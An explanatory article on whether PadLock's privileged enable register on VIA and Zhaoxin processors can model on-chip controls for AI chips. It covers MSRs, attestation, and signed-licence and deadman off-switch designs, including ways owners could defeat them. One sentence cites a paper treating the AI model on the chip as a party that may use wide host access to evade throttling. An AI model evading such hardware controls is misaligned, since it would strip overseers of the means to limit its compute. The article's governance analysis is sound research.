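# Can a privileged register that switches an accelerator on and off serve as a model for on-chip controls on AI chips?

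## Registers, privilege and the idea of controls built into AI chips

On-chip controls are features built into a processor, or into the housing around it, that report on how people use the chip or limit what they can do with it. Researchers and US lawmakers have proposed them for AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models, largely because a government that restricts sales of these chips cannot reliably tell where they end up. Many of the proposed controls have not been built, but switches on chips are much older than the proposals. One example is in PadLock, a set of encryption and random-number units that the Taiwanese firm VIA Technologies built into its processors from 2003. Those processors belong to the x86 family, which most personal computers and servers use. PadLock's units and AI chips are both accelerators, hardware that performs one class of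 computation faster than a general-purpose processor does. Privileged software turns PadLock's units on and off by writing to a register, and this arrangement is the candidate model for controls on AI chips.

### Registers and privilege levels

A register is a small piece of storage inside a processor, often 32 or 64 bits wide. Most of the registers that programmers deal with hold numbers used in a calculation, but control registers hold settings. A designer can wire one bit of a control register, called an enable bit, to part of the chip so that the part works when the bit is 1 and stays idle when it is 0.

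If any program could write to the control registers, one faulty or hostile program could reconfigure the machine for all the others. x86 processors therefore run code at one of four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. According to the introductory article *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection*, these levels restrict access to memory, to the ports that lead to other devices, and to certain instructions. In practice, operating systems mostly use two levels. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, runs at level 0, and ordinary applications run at level 3. When an application attempts something reserved for the kernel, the processor blocks it and raises a general-protection exception, an error that passes control to the kernel.

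Model-specific registers, or MSRs, are control registers behind this barrier. The name goes back to test registers that Intel put into its 386 and 486 processors and then dropped from the Pentium. It no longer fits very well, because some MSRs are now common to many processors, while others exist only on one vendor's chips or on a single model, according to OSDev Wiki's *Model Specific Registers*. To change an MSR, software loads the register's number and the new value, then executes the WRMSR instruction. The RDMSR instruction reads the value back. According to Intel's manual entries *RDMSR* and *WRMSR*, code can use these instructions only at privilege level 0 or in real-address mode, the unprotected mode in which an x86 processor starts up. Otherwise the processor raises the general-protection exception.

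This barrier checks the privilege level of the code running at that moment, not who installed the code. Linux has an optional kernel module that presents the MSRs as a file, so anyone with the right permissions on the machine can read and write them using ordinary tools. The operator (whoever administers the machine and controls its operating system and firmware settings) can grant those permissions.

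Before software uses a feature, it has to check whether the chip has it. It does this with CPUID, an instruction that Intel introduced in 1993. Software loads a number that selects a category of information, executes CPUID and reads the result from a few registers. One category contains the manufacturer's name in twelve characters. Another contains feature flags, one bit per feature, including a flag for the presence of MSRs. Some flags come in pairs. For example, one bit shows that the processor has a set of instructions for saving its internal state, and the next bit shows that the operating system has enabled them. PadLock's flags follow the same pattern. CPUID needs no privilege, so any application can run it.

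A CPUID result does not prove which chip is in the machine, however. On several processors, including VIA's C3, C7 and Nano, privileged software can change the manufacturer's name that CPUID returns by writing to an MSR, and people have used this to unlock optimisations that some programs reserve for Intel chips. Apple's Rosetta 2, which translates x86 programs to run on Apple's own processors, returns "GenuineIntel". This hardly matters to a program deciding which instructions to use, but it matters a great deal to an outsider trying to establish what somebody else's computer is doing.

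### Firmware, operating system and hypervisor

When a computer starts, it first runs firmware, which on a PC is the BIOS or its successor, UEFI. Firmware sets the initial values of the MSRs at every start-up and then hands over to the operating system. This order matters because some registers have a lock bit. Once firmware sets that bit, not even the kernel, which runs at level 0, can write to the register until a specified reset. The operator can often change the locked value by restarting the machine and altering the firmware settings.

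Privilege is relative to a layer of the system, and there may be another layer beneath it. A hypervisor, for example, is software that lets several operating systems share one machine. Intel calls it a virtual-machine monitor and describes it as a host with full control. It can intercept a guest kernel's attempt to write to an MSR and pass the write on, change it or drop it. A customer who rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider may therefore hold level 0 inside that machine and still be unable to change a setting the provider has fixed.

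Most AI chips are separate devices from the main processor and have their own privilege levels. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the most widely used AI chips, contain small microcontrollers called Falcons. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page, which covers designs up to the Ampere generation of 2020, describes three modes for the code that runs on them. Code in the most trusted mode can access nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its cryptographic signature before running it. Only code in this mode can set up a certain write-protected region of memory; the host computer's processor cannot. So a kernel with full control of its own processor's MSRs still doesn't have full control of the GPU in the same computer.

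Nvidia's newer chips also have settings that look much more like PadLock's. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page describes configuration "knobs" for features such as error correction and confidential computing (a mode that shields data from the rest of the machine). Each knob has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a stored value, which applies after it.

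### Signatures, nonces, roots of trust and attestation

A register write succeeds or fails depending on the privilege of the code that makes it. Many proposed controls for AI chips would instead rely on messages from outside the machine, and these need cryptography.

A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from NIST, the US standards institute, states that signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes to data and to authenticate the signer. A signature stays valid after its first use, so someone who records a signed message could present it again a year later. NIST's glossary entry for *nonce*, a number used once, describes it as a random or non-repeating value that guards against such replays. The receiver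 issues a fresh nonce and accepts only a reply whose signature covers it.

The public key that a chip uses to check signatures must be stored where nobody can replace it. Chipmakers can put it in read-only memory, whose contents are fixed at manufacture, or in fuses, which are on-chip memory that can be written only once. Fuses can also hold a different key for each chip or permanently disable a feature.

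Every chain of checks starts with a component that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. NIST's *roots of trust* entry describes it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, it is a dedicated security processor that starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the power comes on, independently of the host. The host's driver software waits for this startup to finish, then sends the processor the location of the next piece of firmware and a signature. The security processor authenticates and starts that firmware, which then authenticates and starts the GPU's main firmware. Any mistake in the code stored in the unchangeable memory cannot be corrected.

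Attestation gives a remote party evidence of a chip's configuration in the form of a signed report. The standard account is *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. In their scheme, an attester produces the evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party uses the appraisal to decide what to do. Inside the attester, one protected environment measures another and signs the result. The two must be isolated so that the measured environment cannot forge a report about itself. A nonce in the report shows only that the chip signed it after the verifier issued the nonce, so the measurements may be older.

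Two details of this scheme are directly relevant to controls on AI chips. First, Birkholz and colleagues state that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to modify or extract its signing keys, since an owner with the keys could forge the evidence. One of their examples is a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to devices that pass attestation, where the possible attackers include the manufacturer's own customer. Second, the result of an attestation can operate a switch. They describe a watchdog, a protected timer that forces a machine to reboot if it stops receiving fresh attestation results, as a defence against malware that blocks updates.

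### Why people want controls inside AI chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has done much to popularise the idea of controls built into AI chips. Its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls them hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help carry out governance policies such as limits on use or checks on compliance.

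The most immediate motive for on-chip controls is export enforcement. According to CNAS, neither exporters nor US officials can reliably tell who holds an AI chip once it has left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Setting up such a company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing one can take years. A chip that revealed its location, or stopped working for unauthorised users, would make this kind of deception less useful.

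Apple's phones contain a security module that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. This makes the phones less attractive to steal, and a similar module could do the same for a rack of AI servers. CNAS also expects research on these mechanisms to help AI developers protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because the mechanisms and the weights face much the same attackers.

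The longer-term hope is that chips could help verify agreements. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting may be tolerable between a regulator and a company that expects to keep dealing with it, but rival states would probably want stronger evidence.

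Each of these motives involves a different party that the control is meant to constrain, whether a smuggler, a thief or a government that has signed a treaty. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) adds a more unusual one, the AI model running on the chip, which may have wide access to the host's software.

Some controls on AI chips do not switch them on or off. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims about its use that another party can check, from "operating licenses", which make the chip's operation depend on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. With verification alone, the chip keeps running whatever the check finds, and people must impose any consequences. The Chip Security Act's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which Rehman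 (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is broader still and includes periodic on-site audits. Congress was still considering the bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A switchable control makes a function of the chip depend on a setting or message that someone can withhold. This may be the operator, as with PadLock, or an authoriser, an outside body whose approval the chip needs before it will run. The function may be a minor feature or the whole chip, and the control may have intermediate settings that slow the chip without stopping it. Some chip firms already sell products with features that they can deactivate remotely.

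### What it would mean for a register to be a model

PadLock's switch could serve as a model for an AI chip in three senses, and people who disagree about its value may have different senses in mind.

In the simplest sense, the register would be a model for the chip's circuitry. One stored bit switches a unit on or off, and the rest of the processor keeps running when the unit is off. The question is whether a similar bit could control the part of an AI chip that does the valuable work, and what else would stop when that part was switched off. A processor with its encryption unit off can still encrypt in software, though more slowly, but an AI chip with its arithmetic units off can't do the work it was built for.

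A register is also an interface. Software discovers through CPUID that a feature exists, learns whether it is on, and can enable it if it has enough privilege. Any control on an AI chip would need similar conventions, because drivers and data-centre software have to handle a chip whose abilities can change. Manuals and kernel code are good evidence here because they record what programmers had to do about a feature that might be missing or off.

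Security matters most to anyone hoping to enforce an export rule. Here it means whether the switch still works when the machine's owner tries to defeat it. That depends far less on the layout of the register's bits than on who can write to the register, who controls the firmware that runs before the operating system, and what the owner can do with physical access to the chip.

PadLock raises two questions. The first is whether a switch that the operator controls can be made to bind the operator. The second is, if it can't, how much of its circuitry and interface would still be worth copying in a design that gives someone else control of the switch. The answers may differ, since an electrician could learn the same wiring from a light switch on an open wall as from one inside a locked cabinet.

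## What the manuals and kernel code say about PadLock's switch

VIA Technologies built up PadLock over about two years. According to its *VIA Security Application Note* (2005), the company started in January 2003 with the Nehemiah processor, which had a random-number generator on the chip. The generator turns electrical noise into random bits, which software needs to make encryption keys. A later revision, or stepping, of Nehemiah added a second noise source and the Advanced Cryptography Engine (ACE), which encrypts and decrypts data with AES, the US government's standard cipher. The Esther processor, sold as the C7, then extended ACE and added a unit that computes hashes (short fingerprints of a file or message) and a multiplier for the very large numbers in public-key encryption.

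The PadLock units are small, and they speed up work that software can also do. VIA Technologies' *VIA Nehemiah Advanced Cryptography Engine Programming Guide* (2003) puts the AES circuitry at about 0.6 square millimetres. VIA's *VIA PadLock Programming Guide* (2005) reports tests on a 1.6 GHz Esther in which hashing a 100-megabyte file took 0.84 seconds with the hash unit and about 2.04 seconds in software. The multiplier raised the rate of one common public-key calculation, with 1,024-bit numbers, from 50 to 195 per second. So on VIA's own figures, the same work takes roughly two to four times as long with these two units off.

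### The conditions for using a unit

Both programming guides set three conditions for using a PadLock unit. The unit must exist on the chip, which VIA decides at manufacture and software cannot change. Privileged software must have enabled it through an MSR. The operating system must also have set bit 9 of the control register CR4, which turns on support for SSE, a set of x86 instructions that work on several numbers at once.

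The SSE condition is a side effect of the chip's layout. PadLock's data travels through the SSE unit's wiring, and VIA Technologies warned programmers that later processors might drop the dependency. While bit 9 of CR4 is 0, PadLock behaves as if it were off, even if its own enable bits are set.

To read PadLock's CPUID flags, a program first runs CPUID with the number 0xC0000000 (the prefix 0x marks base 16). If CPUID returns 0xC0000001 or higher, the processor has an extra set of feature flags, and the program runs CPUID again with 0xC0000001 to get them. Each unit has two flags, one for "present" and one for "enabled".

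| Unit | Job | "Present" flag | "Enabled" flag | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | Random bits | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | MSR 0x110B, bit 6 |
| ACE | AES encryption | Bit 6 | Bit 7 | MSR 0x1107, bit 28 |
| ACE2 | AES with extra modes | Bit 8 | Bit 9 | MSR 0x1107, bit 28 |
| Hash engine | SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes | Bit 10 | Bit 11 | MSR 0x1107, bit 28 |
| Montgomery multiplier | Large-number arithmetic | Bit 12 | Bit 13 | MSR 0x1107, bit 28 |

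Bit *n* of a binary number is worth 2 to the power *n*, so on a Nehemiah with the generator and the AES unit both switched on, the generator's two flags contribute 4 + 8 and the AES unit's contribute 64 + 128. The total is 204, or 0xCC. If the kernel clears bit 28 of MSR 0x1107, the AES unit's "enabled" flag, worth 128, drops to 0 and the total becomes 76, or 0x4C. Its "present" flag stays at 1 because the unit is still on the chip. A Nehemiah that never had an AES unit would return 0x0C, so a program can tell a missing unit from one that is switched off.

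On an Esther, bit 28 has wider effects. Clearing it turns off both versions of ACE, the hash engine and the multiplier together, which changes the PadLock flags from 0x3FCC, their value with everything on, to 0x154C. VIA gave the generator its own switch but documented no way to turn off the hash engine alone, for example.

### Registers, faults and resets

MSR 0x1107, the Function Control Register, holds settings for various processor features, and one of its bits is for PadLock. MSR 0x110B is used only for the random-number generator. Besides the enable bit, it has fields that select a noise source, bypass the circuit that evens out the raw bits, and adjust a voltage inside the generator. The enable bit controls the clock signal, the regular pulse that drives a digital circuit. When the bit is 0, the pulses stop, which stops the generator and saves a little power.

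If a program tries to use a unit that is off, the processor raises an invalid-opcode fault, as it would for an instruction that does not exist. The program gets the same fault on a chip that lacks the unit. The kernel can tell the two cases apart by the flags or by the register. It can read and write MSR 0x110B on a chip that has the generator, even while the generator is off, but trying to do so on a chip without one causes a general-protection exception. The 2005 guide describes the same behaviour for the AES unit and MSR 0x1107.

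A careful program therefore checks the flags before it does anything else. VIA's sample program for testing the generator prints an error message and exits unless both of the generator's flags are 1. Its options for changing the generator's settings rely on a separate device driver that can write to MSRs, though according to a comment in the code, any method of writing to them is fine.

A hardware reset puts the switches back to their defaults. MSR 0x110B always starts at 0x40, which means the generator is on and its other settings are 0. The units behind MSR 0x1107 are also on by default, although VIA qualifies this with "usually" in its description of the flags. The reset clears CR4 too, so none of the units can run until the operating system turns on SSE support, which it routinely does anyway. INIT, a milder signal, also clears CR4 but leaves the generator's register alone, so a generator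 that an operator has turned off stays off after an INIT but is switched on again by a full reset.

### How Linux and FreeBSD treat the switch

Manuals describe what the switch can do, but kernel start-up code is better evidence of what happens to it on working machines. In the two open-source systems whose code is easiest to compare, the kernel turns the switch on.

When Linux starts on one of these processors, it checks that the extra CPUID category exists and reads the flags. If the AES unit's "present" flag is 1 and its "enabled" flag is 0, Linux reads MSR 0x1107, sets bit 28 without changing the other bits, and writes the value back. It also records in the system log that it has enabled the unit. It repeats the procedure for the generator, using bit 6 of MSR 0x110B. Finally, it rereads the CPUID flags and saves them for the rest of the kernel to use.

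On the example machine, the flags are 0x4C when Linux starts. The AES unit's bits are 0x40, meaning it is present but disabled, so Linux sets bit 28. The generator's bits are 0x0C, meaning it is present and enabled, so Linux leaves MSR 0x110B unchanged. At the end, Linux saves the flags as 0xCC.

FreeBSD does less checking. Revision 365642 of its start-up code turns on SSE support, then reads the PadLock flags but tests only the "present" ones. If the generator exists, FreeBSD sets the generator's enable bit, whether or not the bit was already 1. If any of the cryptographic units exists, it does the same with bit 28 of MSR 0x1107. The redundant writes do little harm. Any write to MSR 0x110B empties the generator's buffers, according to VIA's guide, but they refill quickly.

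FreeBSD never reads the "enabled" flags and records the units as available because they are present. Linux reads the flags again after its writes. If something beneath the kernel, such as a hypervisor, silently dropped a write, Linux's saved flags could still show the unit as off, while FreeBSD would treat it as usable. Anyone writing drivers for an AI chip with switchable features would face the same choice, and Linux's approach looks like the better one.

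In either system, a firmware setting that turned PadLock off would last only until the kernel loaded. Both kernels enable a disabled unit without checking why it was off or prompting anyone first. An operator who wanted to keep the unit off would have to modify the start-up code or clear the bit again later, and someone with control of the kernel can do either.

### What the switch was for

VIA Technologies calls turning a unit on "a privileged operation but rarely needs to be done", since the AES unit is normally on after a reset. The guides explain that turning the generator off saves power, but they give no reason for turning off the AES unit.

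The guides explain in far more detail how multiple programs can use PadLock at once. VIA wanted applications to use it directly, without a device driver or any other help from the operating system, and without exposing one program's keys or data to another. Its engineers therefore made each AES instruction self-contained. The program puts the memory addresses of its key, data and settings into ordinary registers, which operating systems already save whenever they switch between programs.

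Loading a key can take longer than encrypting a block of data, so the AES unit keeps the last key it loaded. A previously unused bit in the processor's flags register shows whether that key is still the right one. Switching to another program clears the bit, and the next AES instruction loads the new program's key. This meant that operating systems written before PadLock could let programs share the unit safely without changes.

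PadLock requires privilege only for configuration. Once the kernel has enabled a unit and SSE support is on, code at any privilege level can use it. The random number generator's settings need this protection because they affect the numbers that every program receives. VIA Technologies likewise lets an application fetch random bits and check the generator's configuration by itself, but requires higher privilege to change that configuration.

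On Nehemiah and Esther, the instruction that fetches random bits also returns a copy of most of the configuration register, which an application can check to decide whether to trust the bits. This check is less reliable when the program requests a long run of random bytes with a single repeated instruction. Code that runs during an interruption could change the settings partway through, so the copy returned at the end might not match the settings in force at the beginning. VIA recommends fetching the bytes in separate steps if this matters. VIA Technologies' *PadLock Quick Reference* (2008), which covers the later Nano processors, no longer documents this check. On those processors, the instruction returns only a count of the bytes stored, and the other bits of the result are undefined.

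PadLock's privilege check thus protects programs from one another and leaves the operator free to choose any setting. VIA also published the generator's voltage adjustment, which it had intended for its own testing, because, according to the 2005 guide, "our philosophy is to provide all existing functions to software".

### Could there be a lock that the manuals leave out?

VIA's guides describe no password, signature or lock for PadLock's enable bits, although other processors have lock bits for some of their features. The 2005 guide says that a WRMSR instruction can set bit 28 of MSR 0x1107 to 1 or 0, and lists no other requirement.

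The manuals and kernel code are good evidence about the documented interface but weaker evidence about the silicon. A programming guide explains how to use a feature, and its publisher may leave out bits meant for testing, other customers or later models. VIA's PadLock guides explain only one bit of MSR 0x1107, though they say the register also controls various other features. They also mark several fields of MSR 0x110B as reserved, with unpredictable contents.

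The guides differ on which chips have the register. According to the 2003 guide, every Nehemiah has MSR 0x1107, but bit 28 cannot be set on a chip without an AES unit. The 2005 guide excludes the early stepping that had only the random number generator. Linux's 32-bit start-up code reads and writes MSR 0x1107 on a range of VIA models that includes Nehemiah, without excluding that stepping, which suggests that the 2003 guide was right.

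The file that contains FreeBSD's PadLock code has a clear example of an undocumented bit. To fix a performance problem on certain AMD processors, FreeBSD clears an MSR bit that AMD's guide for kernel developers does not describe. According to a comment in the code, the fix came from Linux. Security researchers have also found undocumented MSRs and MSR bits on x86 processors by testing the hardware.

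Documentation is still patchy for PadLock's successors. In a March 2026 discussion about the same category of CPUID flags, one participant asked for far more documentation. Ludloff (2026), in *Re: KVM: x86: Add KVM-only CPUID.0xC0000001:EDX feature bits*, replied that manuals for PadLock and two other features were available, though cumbersome to download, and that details of two more features were harder to find.

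The kernel code makes it less likely that firmware on ordinary machines routinely locks PadLock's enable bits. If it did, the writes in Linux and FreeBSD would fail or have no effect, and developers would probably have added a workaround. For example, FreeBSD's code for AMD processors skips certain MSR writes inside a virtual machine because the attempt would cause an exception. The PadLock code in both kernels has nothing similar. A hidden lock could still exist, but if it does, it is probably not set on the machines people use.

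### PadLock in 2026

PadLock has lasted longer than VIA's own processors. Zhaoxin, a Chinese chipmaker that began as a joint venture between VIA and the Shanghai government, still uses the PadLock name and the same category of CPUID flags, but it moved the switch. In Linux's start-up code for Zhaoxin processors, the AES unit's enable bit is bit 7 of MSR 0x1257. A proposed rewrite of that code, *x86/cpu/zhaoxin: Use parsed CPUID(0xc0000001)*, would change how the kernel looks up the flags, but the kernel would still turn on any unit that is present but disabled.

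No MSR controls Zhaoxin's newer units, and code at any privilege level can use them. *Expose Zhaoxin CPUID 0xC0000001 EDX Cryptographic Features* (Hai, 2026) describes five groups of these units. Two implement Chinese national standards for encryption, hashing and signatures. The others are a second-generation random-number generator, a unit for longer hashes and one for the arithmetic behind RSA, a widely used public-key method. Each group still has separate "present" and "enabled" flags, but the hardware always gives both the same value.

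Hai (2026), in *Expose Zhaoxin RNG2 CPUID Feature*, gives a practical reason for reporting both flags to virtual machines even though they carry the same information: some programs check one and some check the other. These software habits have kept PadLock's interface on units that no longer have the switch. The patches don't explain why Zhaoxin left the switch out, but its absence fits VIA's earlier remark that hardly anyone needed to use it.

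Hai wrote the patches for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. KVM has a list of the CPUID flags that it can report to virtual machines. The list already included flags for PadLock's older units, such as the hash engine and the multiplier, but not for Zhaoxin's newer ones. Before an earlier patch by Hai, *KVM: x86: allow CPUID 0xC000_0000 to proceed on Zhaoxin CPUs*, KVM answered queries about any of these flags only on processors that identified themselves as Centaur, the name of VIA's design subsidiary.

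The 2026 change adds 20 lines to the kernel. Hai posted the first version in May and the third in June. Christopherson (2026) replied to the third version on 14 July and accepted all five patches. They reached the main Linux kernel on 25 August, during development of version 7.3, in a large set of KVM updates that Torvalds (2026) recorded in *kernel/linux.git/virt, branch v7.3-rc1*.

These patches let a host report the units to a virtual machine, but not control access to them. The instructions need no privilege, have no MSR switch and need no support from KVM, so a program that ignored the flags could presumably have run them before the patches. Hiding a flag keeps software that checks it from using the unit, which covers most ordinary programs, but offers little protection against someone who already knows the unit is there. On AI chips, removing a feature from the list that software reads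 would help with compatibility, but a separate mechanism would have to enforce the restriction.

Linux has narrowed its support for one of the original units. In November 2025, the kernel developer Eric Biggers proposed disabling the driver for PadLock's hash engine, calling it "known broken" because it computed wrong hashes. AlanSong-oc (2025), in *Re: crypto: padlock-sha - Disable broken driver*, replied for Zhaoxin in December that there was no platform for verifying the existing driver, that the older processors were now rare, and that writing a new driver might be easier than extending the old one. Xu (2025), in the same thread, suggested adding Zhaoxin support to the kernel's cryptographic library instead.

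The wrong hashes came from a difference between VIA's chips and Zhaoxin's. VIA's 2005 guide allows a program to ask for the hash of an empty message, which has a definite value. The patch *crypto: padlock-sha - Disable for Zhaoxin processor* (AlanSong-oc, 2026) explains that the same instruction does nothing on Zhaoxin processors when the length is zero. Zhaoxin's SHA-1 instruction also needs more memory for its result than the driver provided. The driver failed its self-tests on these chips, and Debian users had reported the failure. The patch disabled the driver on Zhaoxin processors only, and *Merge tag 'libcrypto-for-linus'* (Torvalds, 2026) brought it into the main kernel on 18 March.

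All this time, the flags could correctly show that the hash unit was present and enabled, but they did not indicate whether it behaved as the driver expected. VIA's own chips had a milder version of the same problem. The first Nehemiah with an AES unit could not correctly prepare keys of the two longer sizes, and the AES unit's flags did not indicate this. Programmers had to check the chip's stepping against the list of known faults.

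Support has not shrunk everywhere. OpenAnolis' *Bug 26706*, from a Chinese open-source operating-system project, adds drivers for Zhaoxin's AES and hash hardware to the project's version of the 6.6 kernel and turns on hash support by default. The main kernel's change was limited to the hash driver and left unchanged the start-up code that finds and switches on PadLock's AES unit and random-number generator.

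## Designs in which a chip needs a signed licence to run

PadLock's units are normally on after a reset and stay on until an operator turns them off. James Petrie, who researches controls for AI chips, has published two designs that reverse this default. In both, the chip does no useful work until it receives a licence, a short message that permits a stated amount of work and carries the authoriser's digital signature. The designs still have something like PadLock's enable bit, a stored number that determines whether part of the chip runs. But an operator's privileges don't help to raise that number, because even a kernel with full control of the machine can only pass a licence to the chip and cannot create a valid one.

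The idea is slightly older than Petrie's designs. In January 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues at CNAS and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published surveys of possible chip controls that included "offline licensing". Both surveys covered many mechanisms and left the details of this one open. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a chip can check an offline licence without a network connection, and the owner can renew it whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available.

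### A licence checked by firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer might be able to add to existing chips through a firmware update. The aim was to have it in use within a year, so the design relies on counters, memory and signature checks that many chips already have.

A licence in this design is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the chip it is for, and a licence number. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, and because every AI chip can already count them. Counting arithmetic operations would give finer control, but the design only needed to turn chips on or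 off.

When the chip starts, it verifies the manufacturer's signature on its firmware. The firmware then looks in the chip's memory for a licence and checks four things:

- The chip's identity matches the one in the licence.
- The licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The allowance is reasonable (a negative number, for example, would fail).
- The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored inside the firmware.

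If the licence passes, the firmware records its number so that it cannot be reused, and adds the cycles it grants to a meter. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computation until someone supplies one. Any cycles left on the meter are lost when the chip powers off, because saving them would require memory that only the chip can rewrite.

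The owner of a disconnected data centre could request licences by collecting the chips' identities and sending them to the regulator through a web portal or by email. Petrie thought the regulator should decide whether to grant licences, since a chipmaker might hesitate to refuse its own customers, but that the chipmaker's existing servers could distribute them.

### What the firmware design takes for granted

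Petrie lists two protections such a chip must have. First, it must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed and reject old versions. Otherwise an owner could reinstall the last release that had no licensing. Second, it needs permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change, to hold the chip's identity and the record of used licences. Petrie rates other features as useful but less important, such as attestation of the firmware version and of licence use, duplicate meters that the chip can compare, and packaging that resists or reveals tampering. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, mentions verified start-up and protection against old firmware. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has both essential protections.

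Memory may be tight. Fuses are the safest place to record used licences, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last about two years with eight-day licences. Larger licences would make the bits last longer, but would also keep a smuggled chip running longer after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the chip could instead generate a request containing random data each time it starts, for the regulator to sign. The chip would then need no record of old licences.

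Another weakness of licences issued in advance is that an owner can save them up. If a regulator stopped approving licences in an emergency, chips with saved licences would keep running. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

The design also leaves much power with the chipmaker. The regulator's public key is inside the firmware, and the manufacturer's signature prevents anyone else from replacing that key. An employee with access to the manufacturer's signing key, or someone who stole it, could release firmware with no licensing. A mistake by the manufacturer could be nearly as bad, because if it signed a release with a security hole, an owner could keep exploiting the hole indefinitely by never installing the fix.

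Chips that are already in use pose a more basic problem, because their owners have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or make the update a condition of easier approval for future purchases. The manufacturer could also tie it to the warranty. These incentives might work on a large cloud company, but not on smugglers, who have no warranty and don't apply for approval. The mechanism would help with smuggled chips only if the manufacturer or an earlier owner had installed it beforehand.

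Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. The paper acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat the design, though they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) said that firmware-based mechanisms could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure. The firmware design has several of these: the program that checks licences, the memory that records used ones, and the mechanism that halts the chip. An attacker who defeats any one of them gains the use of the whole chip.

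*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly rates licences added to current chips through firmware as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", but adds that tamper-evident measures such as security cameras might make up for this. Installing cameras requires access to the building. Parties to a treaty might agree to that, but an export regulator usually can't install cameras around chips it has lost track of.

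### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's 2025 design moves the licence check out of the firmware and into the circuitry, and repeats it thousands of times. Each copy is a "security block", a small circuit that controls some simple but necessary part of the chip's work. A block might perform additions, for example, or send packets of data left or right depending on the first bit of their address. The cycle for each block is as follows:

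1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, in this case a random 128-bit number. Other circuitry on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them out, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The licence comes back to the block, which checks the signature against a public key built into its own wiring.
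5. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another licence arrives.

Each licence is valid for only one nonce, so a block can reject old licences without keeping a permanent record of them. Stockpiling licences is also harder than in the firmware design, because nobody can prepare a licence before the block generates the nonce.

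Petrie treats everything outside the security block as untrusted, including the circuitry that carries the messages. The owner, the kernel and the data-centre network can all read, delay or discard a licence, but doing so doesn't give the owner extra use of the chip, because a lost licence only leaves the block without an allowance. The kernel can at most pass licences to the block, whereas in PadLock it decides whether the accelerator runs by writing to the register.

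The allowance is a fixed number of operations with no expiry date, so if the authoriser stops issuing licences, a busy chip stops sooner than one that is powered on but mostly idle.

#### Why silence means "off"

A deadman's switch stops a machine unless someone keeps holding it, like the handle in a train driver's cab. Petrie uses this arrangement because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection, and a smuggler could easily block it. In Petrie's design, a chip needs messages to stay on, so blocking them cannot keep it running.

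Most proposals for emergency shutdown leave AI systems running until someone orders them off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) describes such orders at levels ranging from a single network address to a whole data centre. Before giving one, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, who controls the relevant switch and how to reach them. That is reasonable for a data centre run by a known company, but nobody may be able to answer those questions about a chip that has passed through a shell company and disappeared. A switch that defaults to off would still work without the answers.

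#### Why the key is part of the wiring

Petrie's design stores the public key in mask ROM, where the data are part of the pattern that the factory prints on the silicon. Antifuses were another option, but like fuses, they are written after manufacture. Using mask ROM reduces the risk that someone writes the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. It also removes the weakness of the firmware design, in which a later release could introduce a different key.

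Because the key is public, the block contains no secret for an attacker to extract. But nobody can replace the key in a finished chip, so if a thief obtained the matching private key, every chip with that public key would accept the thief's licences for the rest of its life. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. With mask ROM, that would mean changing the printed pattern for each batch.

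#### Why there are thousands of blocks

Petrie's design is meant to reverse the advantage attackers usually have, which is that they need to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Defeating one block frees one small piece of logic, and the chip's calculations will still go wrong if other pieces have halted. The attacker has to deal with blocks all over the chip without damaging the working circuitry beside them.

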